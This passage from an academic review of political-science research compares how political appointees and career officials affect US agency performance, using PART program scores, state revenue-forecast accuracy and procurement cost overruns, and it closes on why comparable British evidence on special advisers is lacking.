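American researchers have asked mostly about the officials themselves. Aberbach and Rockman found a shift to the right among top managers, which supports the claim that Reagan changed who ran the agencies. Lewis notes that surveys in 1991–92 confirmed the trend. The comparison covers both appointees and career officials, so it does not by itself show how far the career service had changed.

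It also measures control only indirectly. A conservative manager may be more willing to carry out a conservative president's orders, but her opinions don't show what she did or whether the president was better informed. If she shares his assumptions, she may be less likely to notice when they are wrong.

The shift may not have lasted. Party registration records from 1997 to 2019 show that Democrats made up about half the federal workforce and as much as 63 per cent of senior executives. Registration and interview answers measure different things, so these figures cannot show exactly when or why the balance changed. But they suggest that later Republican presidents could not rely on Reagan's appointments for sympathetic senior executives.

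Other surveys examine the damage that models of official expertise predict. The political scientist Mark Richardson surveyed federal executives about politics in their agencies. Career officials who disagreed with their agency's appointees on policy were more likely to see the agency as politicized. Those who did were more likely to leave and less likely to do the things that build expertise.

Gailmard and Patty's model would predict this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that appointees caused it. An official who dislikes the new administration's policies may call her agency politicized, lose interest in her work and look for another job because of that dislike. She might have done so even if the president had appointed nobody new to her agency.

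Bertelli and Lewis (2013), in *Policy Influence, Agency-Specific Expertise, and Exit*, found that federal executives were more likely to intend to leave when senior executives had little influence over policy. Like Gailmard and Patty, they considered how much an official's skills are worth to another employer.

An intention to leave is weaker evidence than a resignation, since people who say they plan to go often stay. Lewis and Limbocker address this by matching executives' survey answers with personnel records to study who left after a new president took office. They point out that conflict can lead a president to target particular officials, or lead officials who expect trouble to leave before the president arrives. An agency can therefore lose experienced people before its new appointees make any decisions.

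Politics may also affect the pay of those who stay. Limbocker and Richardson (2016) combined a survey of more than 3,500 senior federal executives with public records of salaries and campaign contributions. They found evidence that politics influenced career officials' pay after accounting for merit. Salary records are harder to dismiss than complaints about morale, but the result depends on how well a survey can measure merit.

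Politicization may hurt presidents most by keeping bad news from them. In *What research tells us about politicization and state capacity*, Moynihan reviews the research and concludes that politicization discourages officials from passing on accurate but unwelcome information. Together with Richardson's findings, this suggests that a president would have fewer people who can spot a problem, and that they would have less reason to report it.

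*Personality Traits and Agency Politicization* (2026), the most recent study, uses a 2022 survey of 1,306 federal officials. It finds that personality, especially neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and other negative emotions), affects how officials experience the presence of appointees. Two people in the same office may therefore report different amounts of political control. This doesn't make their reports false, but in any of these surveys, a difference between two agencies could partly reflect who works there. The 2022 survey also predates the rise in appointee numbers and the loss of job protections in Trump's second term, so it can't show how officials reacted to them.

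### Three honest accounts of one paper

Ministers, advisers and officials can give a researcher conflicting answers in interviews without anyone lying. Suppose officials write a paper warning that a plan to close three prisons will leave too few cells. The minister's adviser knows the minister has already promised the closures and decides not to show her the paper.

The official says that advisers block important warnings. The adviser says that he saves the minister time and that his advice usually agrees with the department's. The minister says that her adviser is invaluable and that she has never felt short of information, but she wouldn't know about a warning that never reached her. A researcher can therefore learn from her account how she feels about her adviser, but little about whether she was well informed.

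Officials can be mistaken as well. If the minister had read the paper at home and rejected it without comment, the official might still have blamed the adviser. Shaw and Eichbaum acknowledge that what looks to officials like obstruction may be a politician's decision not to take their advice.

A higher response rate would not solve this problem, because each respondent would still know only part of what happened. Researchers would need to compare the department's list of submissions with the papers that reached the minister, then show her a sample of the missing ones and ask which she would have wanted to read. They could tell from her answers whether the adviser had kept back papers she wanted, such as the prison paper, or had done his job by removing papers she would nearly always have thrown out.

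## Statistical studies of control and performance

Survey answers depend on what officials noticed and how they felt about it. Other researchers have used records of agencies' output, program scores, tax forecast accuracy and contract overruns. These records can show whether an agency changed course under a new boss and whether its work got better or worse, but not what a president knew.

### Agencies under a new head

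Wood and Waterman (1991), in *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, tracked the output of seven US agencies through the end of Jimmy Carter's presidency and the start of Ronald Reagan's to find out which of the tools politicians use on agencies had any effect. Studies of this kind rely on timing. Suppose an agency carries out about 400 inspections a month for three years, then about 250 a month starting in April, when a new head takes over. If Congress doesn't cut the agency's budget until October, the cut can't explain the drop in April.

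All seven agencies responded to political tools. Appointments had the most effect, ahead of budget changes, legislation, signals from Congress and reorganizations. This is good evidence of control because it is based on what several agencies did. Output is a poor measure of quality, though. An agency that inspects fewer factories may have stopped bothering safe ones or stopped looking for dangerous ones.

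Presidents share the power to choose agency heads with the Senate, and they had that power long before politicization became a concern. If a new head can change an agency's output on her own, a president has less reason to send more appointees to help her, and Lewis argues that sending them can make the agency harder to control.

Patronage gave politicians a cruder kind of control. *Political Budget Cycles and the Civil Service* relies on US states having introduced merit systems in different years. The reforms brought in competitive examinations and stopped politicians from firing staff for political reasons or demanding political work from them. Under patronage, highway spending was 9 per cent higher in the year before an election and 12 per cent higher in the election year. Highway officials whose jobs depended on politicians apparently spent more when the politicians needed votes. They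 were responsive, but they may have delayed repairs that were needed in other years.

### Which party officials belong to

A president who wants control also needs sympathetic officials. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registration files to classify almost two million officials as Democrats, Republicans or independents. About 80 per cent of political appointees were Democrats under Clinton and Obama, and about 30 per cent under George W. Bush and Trump. The party shares among career officials hardly moved when the presidency changed hands.

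The president's party made the least difference to appointees' partisanship in the most senior posts, where a Democratic president raised the chance that an appointee was a Democrat by 25 percentage points. The increase was 59 points among appointed members of the Senior Executive Service and 55 among Schedule C appointees. Spenkuch and colleagues suggest Senate confirmation as a likely reason, since most nominees for the most senior posts need it. A president's most reliable partisans therefore tend to hold posts with less authority. Appointees of all kinds filled only about 0.24 per cent of federal positions.

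### How a program got its grade

Performance is harder to measure than party membership because it is hard to compare work as different as the Secret Service's and a scholarship fund's. Between 2002 and 2008, the George W. Bush administration graded almost every federal program on a single scale, the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART).

For each program, budget examiners at the Office of Management and Budget and agency officials together answered 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the program's purpose was clear. An agency that disagreed with an examiner could appeal to the examiner's superiors. The answers produced scores from 0 to 100 in four sections, which the budget office combined into a weighted total, the PART score. The office also rated each program effective, moderately effective, adequate, ineffective or "results not demonstrated". In the 2006 budget, the new scores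 ranged from 14, for a land acquisition program in the Bureau of Indian Affairs, to 96, for a State Department program of cultural exchanges.

Lewis used the first 614 programs in his 2007 article. He identified the chief of the bureau responsible for each one and established how 242 of the 245 chiefs had got their jobs. Of these 242, 62 per cent were Senate-confirmed appointees, 11 per cent were appointed members of the Senior Executive Service, and 25 per cent were career members.

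| Section of the PART score | Weight | Career chiefs | Senate-confirmed chiefs | Appointed members of the Senior Executive Service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose and design | 20% | 88.3 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
| Strategic planning | 10% | 71.4 | 70.2 | 66.3 |
| Program management | 20% | 84.0 | 77.9 | 81.8 |
| Results | 50% | 56.1 | 47.4 | 39.1 |
| Total | 100% | 69.6 | 63.5 | 58.7 |

Career chiefs outscored Senate-confirmed chiefs in every section, but most of their 6.1-point overall lead came from the results section. They scored 8.7 points higher in that section, which counted for half the total and so accounted for 4.3 points of the lead. The purpose and design section, in which the president's budget office judged whether a program made sense, accounted for less than half a point.

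### Appointed and career bureau chiefs

The raw averages may be misleading because appointees and career officials run different kinds of programs. The average program under a Senate-confirmed chief had a budget of $2.2 billion, compared with $411 million under a career chief. Lewis therefore controlled for program type and budget, the number of programs in the bureau, and whether the chief served a fixed term or chaired a commission. In a second version, he also controlled for the politics at the time the program began. Programs under appointees scored 5 to 6 points lower in both versions.

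That difference is modest. Lewis estimates that it would move a program from the 5th percentile to the 10th, or from the 90th to the 95th. The type of program mattered far more. Programs that distribute money through block grants or formulas scored 15 to 17 points below research programs, whoever ran them.

To explain the gap, Lewis replaced the label "appointee" with details of each chief's career. Seventy-one per cent of career chiefs had worked in the bureau before they ran it, compared with 25 per cent of Senate-confirmed chiefs and 37 per cent of appointed members of the Senior Executive Service. Career chiefs had also been in the post for an average of 38 months, compared with 20 and 17 months respectively for the two groups of appointees.

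Both differences were associated with higher scores. Programs scored 4 to 5 points higher when their chief had previously worked in the bureau, and 2 to 2.5 points higher with ten more months in charge, although the benefit of longer tenure faded after seven to ten years. Together, these differences would account for most of the gap. A chief who has risen through a farm loan bureau knows which figures its staff manipulate, and by her third year in charge she has overseen a whole budget from request to spending. Programs whose chiefs served fixed terms scored 11 to 12 points higher than others, which fits the same explanation, but few chiefs had such terms.

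The appointees had more management experience outside government, and the Senate-confirmed chiefs had slightly more education, but neither was associated with higher total scores. Experience in Congress or the White House raised the purpose and design score by 13 to 14 points, but not the scores for planning, management or results. People who have worked for politicians seem to be good at describing a program in terms that the president's staff will accept, a skill close to what Moe means by responsive competence.

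### Objections to the gap

Lewis's evidence is weakest for the appointed members of the Senior Executive Service. Their raw average is the lowest of all, but there were fewer than 30 of them. When he controls for other factors, their estimated gap shrinks to 2.8 points, with a margin of error of more than 5 points either way. The gap becomes large and significant again when he counts each chief once instead of once per program, so the result is too sensitive to the counting method to be reliable.

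The five-category grades are another weak point, because Lewis found no significant difference in them between appointees and career chiefs in his full models. He replies that the categories carry less information than the scores and were easier to manipulate for political reasons. He is right that they carry less information, since a program that rises from 51 to 69 may stay in the same category. His point about manipulation is less convincing, because officials who could manipulate the categories could presumably have tried to manipulate the answers behind the scores too.

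A more basic objection is that presidents may give appointees the harder programs or send them to bureaus that are already failing, in which case the appointees may not have caused the low scores. Lewis replies that he controls for the features that make a program hard to run, that nobody has explained why presidents would assign appointees this way, and that a statistical test for such selection found nothing to correct. That test offers limited reassurance, because when Gallo and Lewis later ran a similar one on appointees who came from campaigns or the party, they estimated a gap of 7 points with a standard error of 15. That result is compatible with a very large penalty or a large bonus.

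Hollibaugh et al. (2014) found that Obama tended to put appointees he chose for political reasons in agencies outside his agenda, and in posts where their contribution would be less noticeable. This is weak evidence that he was not sending them to rescue failing programs. But programs that the White House ignores may also get less money and fewer staff, and score badly for that reason.

The Republican administration's views may also have biased the grades, since programs begun under Democratic presidents scored about 3.5 points lower than others. This would distort the comparison between chiefs only if the bias affected one group more than the other, and Lewis points out that an administration would be more likely to favor its own appointees. If it did, the true gap is larger than 5 or 6 points.

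Finally, some appointees may have wanted their programs to fail. A Republican appointee in charge of a welfare program she opposes might run it badly on purpose, which the president would consider a success. Lewis tested this by leaving out programs that Democrats had created while they held both Congress and the presidency. This should have narrowed the gap if sabotage explained it, but the gap grew.

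### Campaign workers in charge

In *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance*, Gallo and Lewis compared all 1,016 programs that the Bush administration had graded, separating appointees who had worked for Bush's campaign or the Republican Party from other appointees. Programs under former campaign staff averaged 55, those under other appointees 69 and those under career managers 73. With agency and program differences held constant, programs under appointees in general scored 5 to 7 points below those under career managers, and programs under campaign or party workers scored another 9 to 13 points below those under other appointees.

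By then the PART, which the White House used in setting budgets, had many critics. In a survey that Gallo and Lewis used, only 18 per cent of career executives who had taken part in the PART said that its scores always or generally picked up real differences between programs in their agency. Another 27 per cent said sometimes, 37 per cent said rarely or never, and the rest did not know. Gallo and Lewis then repeated their analysis for agencies where more than half the respondents had said at least "sometimes". The gaps remained, and the one between appointees and career managers was slightly larger.

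That check strengthens the general finding. With more programs to compare, Gallo and Lewis also found the gap in the categorical grades, which strengthens the finding further and removes one of the objections to the 2007 article.

The finding about campaign workers is less certain. It rests on eight people who ran 57 programs, or 16 people and 84 programs if party staff are included. With so few managers, one person in a troubled department can shift the result. When Gallo and Lewis compared programs only within the same cabinet department, the extra penalty fell to between 4 and 6 points and was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance. When they broadened the definition to include anyone newspapers had linked to the campaign, the penalty appeared only after they left out programs they had assigned to a cabinet secretary for lack of a more direct manager. That exclusion is reasonable,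 because a secretary of education does not run each grant program herself, but the result also depends on it.

The later study also undermines Lewis's explanation for the gap. Previous work in the bureau no longer made a detectable difference. Time in the job still helped, but each extra year added only about 0.7 points, roughly a quarter of the earlier estimate. Career managers in these data had served about 1.3 years longer than most appointees, so that difference would explain only about one point of a gap of 5 or more. Programs under appointees scored lower in both studies, but the reason is less certain than it seemed in 2007.

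Gallo and Lewis suggest that some of the harm may arise because staff have less reason to stay and train when outsiders get the top jobs. Comparing chiefs' résumés would not reveal this effect.

### Appointed directors and career forecasters

A counterweight is supposed to improve the work of career staff by adding something they lack, so the most relevant comparison is between mixed teams and uniform ones. *Political Appointments, Civil Service Systems, and Bureaucratic Competence* (Krause, Lewis and Douglas, 2006) compares the two in the offices that forecast tax revenue for US state governors, using data from 1987 to 2002. If a budget office forecasts $9.5 billion and the state collects $10 billion, the error is 5 per cent. The average error was 7.1 per cent, and state averages ranged from 2.8 per cent in Wisconsin to 24.3 per cent in Alaska.

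Revenue forecasts are a useful test because they are a form of advice that anyone can check a year later. Appointees like high forecasts, which let a Republican governor promise tax cuts and a Democratic one promise spending. Career forecasters tend to prefer low ones, because a shortfall causes a crisis and a surplus draws few complaints. Krause and colleagues expected these biases to offset each other when the director and the staff got their jobs in different ways.

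States differ in who chooses the budget director and in whether the staff are appointed on merit or serve at will, meaning the director can hire and dismiss them freely. The table gives the average errors implied by one of the study's main models, with other conditions held constant.

| Who chooses the budget director | Error with merit staff | Error with at-will staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The governor alone | 5.9% | 10.4% |
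| The governor, subject to a check such as legislative approval | 5.3% | 9.5% |
| A department head | 7.7% | 6.5% |

Forecasts were worst in offices where the governor chose the director and the staff had no merit protection. When the governor alone chose the director, having merit-protected staff cut the forecast error by 4.5 percentage points, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

For counterweights, the most relevant comparison is whether career forecasters do better under a director chosen by the governor than under one chosen by a department head. The estimated error is lower under the governor's choice, at 5.9 per cent instead of 7.7, but a gap that large would turn up by chance about one time in five, and it disappeared under the study's second statistical method. Department heads chose the director in only 6 per cent of cases, about 47 out of 790, so the data could hardly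 have settled the matter. The apparent benefit of putting a department head's choice in charge of at-will staff loses statistical significance when Krause and colleagues leave out Texas.

They conclude that balancing political bosses with career staff improves competence. Their data firmly support the claim that a political boss does much better with protected career staff. It is plausible but unproven that career staff do better with a political boss.

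There is some evidence that political appointees can offset the caution of permanent officials. Merit staff working under a director chosen by a department head produced cautious revenue forecasts, and giving the governor the power to appoint the director reduced that caution by 2.4 to 3.2 percentage points of revenue. If career forecasts are habitually 4 per cent too low and the director raises them by 3 per cent, they become more accurate, even if the director only wanted money for a tax cut. But if the forecasts were already accurate, the same increase would make them worse.

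Some states' revenue might also have been harder to forecast to begin with, and those states might have chosen their budget systems for that reason. Krause and colleagues looked at the nine cases in which a state changed its system during the period. They found no sign that unusually volatile revenue had preceded the changes, though unexpected swings in revenue had preceded three of them.

Over three-quarters of the observations came from states with more than one official forecast, usually because the legislature had its own budget office. Krause and colleagues expected this second source of advice to keep governors' forecasters honest, but it made no detectable difference to their accuracy. In states where a joint group issued a consensus forecast, the governor's forecast was about 2 points less accurate, largely because it was too cautious. The finding on second forecasts resembles the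 laboratory experiment in which receivers did no better with two advisers than with one. However, Krause and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the governor's forecast, and legislators may still have made better decisions by comparing it with the other one.

The evidence from federal forecasts is less clear. According to Lewis, studies of federal agencies found no differences in the accuracy of current-year forecasts attributable to agency design. The Office of Management and Budget was more optimistic than the less politicized Social Security Administration in some longer-range forecasts, but its optimism did not vary with the number of its appointees. In a later article, *Politics Can Limit Policy Opportunism in Fiscal Institutions* (2013), Krause, Lewis and Douglas argue that electoral incentives and time horizons shape state forecasts, as does institutional design. The same team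 of appointees and permanent officials may therefore behave differently in an election year.

### Career officials who oppose the president

The presidents Moe describes may still be right to distrust career staff. Spenkuch and colleagues used their party data to test whether officials work less well for a president they oppose. They studied procurement officers, who award and supervise government contracts, because delays and cost overruns are easy to measure. The data covered more than a million contracts and 15,187 officers from 2004 to 2019.

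The study compared each officer's performance under different presidents. A Republican officer worked for a president of her own party until January 2009 and for one from the other party afterwards, in the same job and with the same training. If her contracts had larger overruns after that date, and a Democratic colleague's had smaller ones, differences in ability between the officers can't be the reason.

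When officers and the president belonged to different parties, cost overruns were higher by about 1 per cent of the contract's original value, or about 6 per cent of the average overrun. On a $10 million contract, that adds about $100,000 to an average overrun of roughly $1.7 million. In a working paper of the same title, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2021) put the increase at 8 per cent of the average overrun. The effect was concentrated in large and uncertain contracts, where an officer's effort matters most, and those contracts also ran late more often. It appeared after Obama replaced Bush and again after Trump replaced Obama.

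Spenkuch and colleagues suggest a morale effect, based on federal surveys in which officials reported working harder and identifying more with their agency's mission when their own party held the White House. Managers had not given these officers harder contracts or more of them, so assignments do not explain their performance.

This supports an important part of Moe's argument. These officers fell short of neutral competence, because they did slightly worse work for presidents they opposed. But most of the average overrun had nothing to do with party. The study also leaves out defense contracts, which make up about a third of all contracts for services and works, and in fifteen states it relies on a data company's guess at each voter's party.

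Spenkuch and colleagues did not compare career officers with appointed ones, so their findings do not directly support adding more appointees. A president could replace opponents with supporters, but those supporters would become the opponents after the next change of party, unless the next president replaced them too. Experience would be lost in each round of replacements. Spenkuch and colleagues cite work by Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco among studies, mostly of developing countries, that have found harmful effects when officials turn over.

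In *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes*, Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues (2019) used the deaths of particular kinds of employees to estimate how competence affects American procurement. Deaths, unlike resignations, are rarely a response to a badly run office. More competent bureaus had fewer delays, smaller overruns and fewer renegotiated contracts, and cooperation within the office seemed to be a large part of the reason. Purging a few disaffected officers could therefore disrupt teamwork enough to outweigh the gain in enthusiasm.

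Lewis's data on bureau chiefs allow a rough check on which effect is bigger. The program grades he used come from the Bush administration, and Democrats have outnumbered Republicans among senior career executives, so many of the career chiefs were probably working for a Republican president they had not voted for. Their programs still scored higher than those run by Bush's appointees.

### Why Britain has no equivalent

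British special advisers cannot run programs, so researchers could not match advisers to results even if the government gave every program a PART score. Researchers also have no comparable set of departments without advisers, because cabinet ministers normally have at least one.

Timing does not isolate the effect of advisers either, because a new adviser usually arrives with a new minister. If a department's output changes that month, the minister is the obvious explanation. A researcher could look for cases where the number of advisers changed under the same minister, but these would be few, and the official list would not show what the extra advisers did.

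The state forecasts suggest a more promising design because they can be compared with what later happened. British officials make many such forecasts, including the cost of a new rail line and the number of people who will claim a benefit. If a department kept the officials' first estimate, the estimate that reached the minister after an adviser had commented, and the eventual figure, a few hundred cases would show whether advisers made estimates more or less accurate. However, the first two figures are in internal drafts, and a minister whose adviser had persuaded officials to lower a railway's estimated cost would have little reason to release them.
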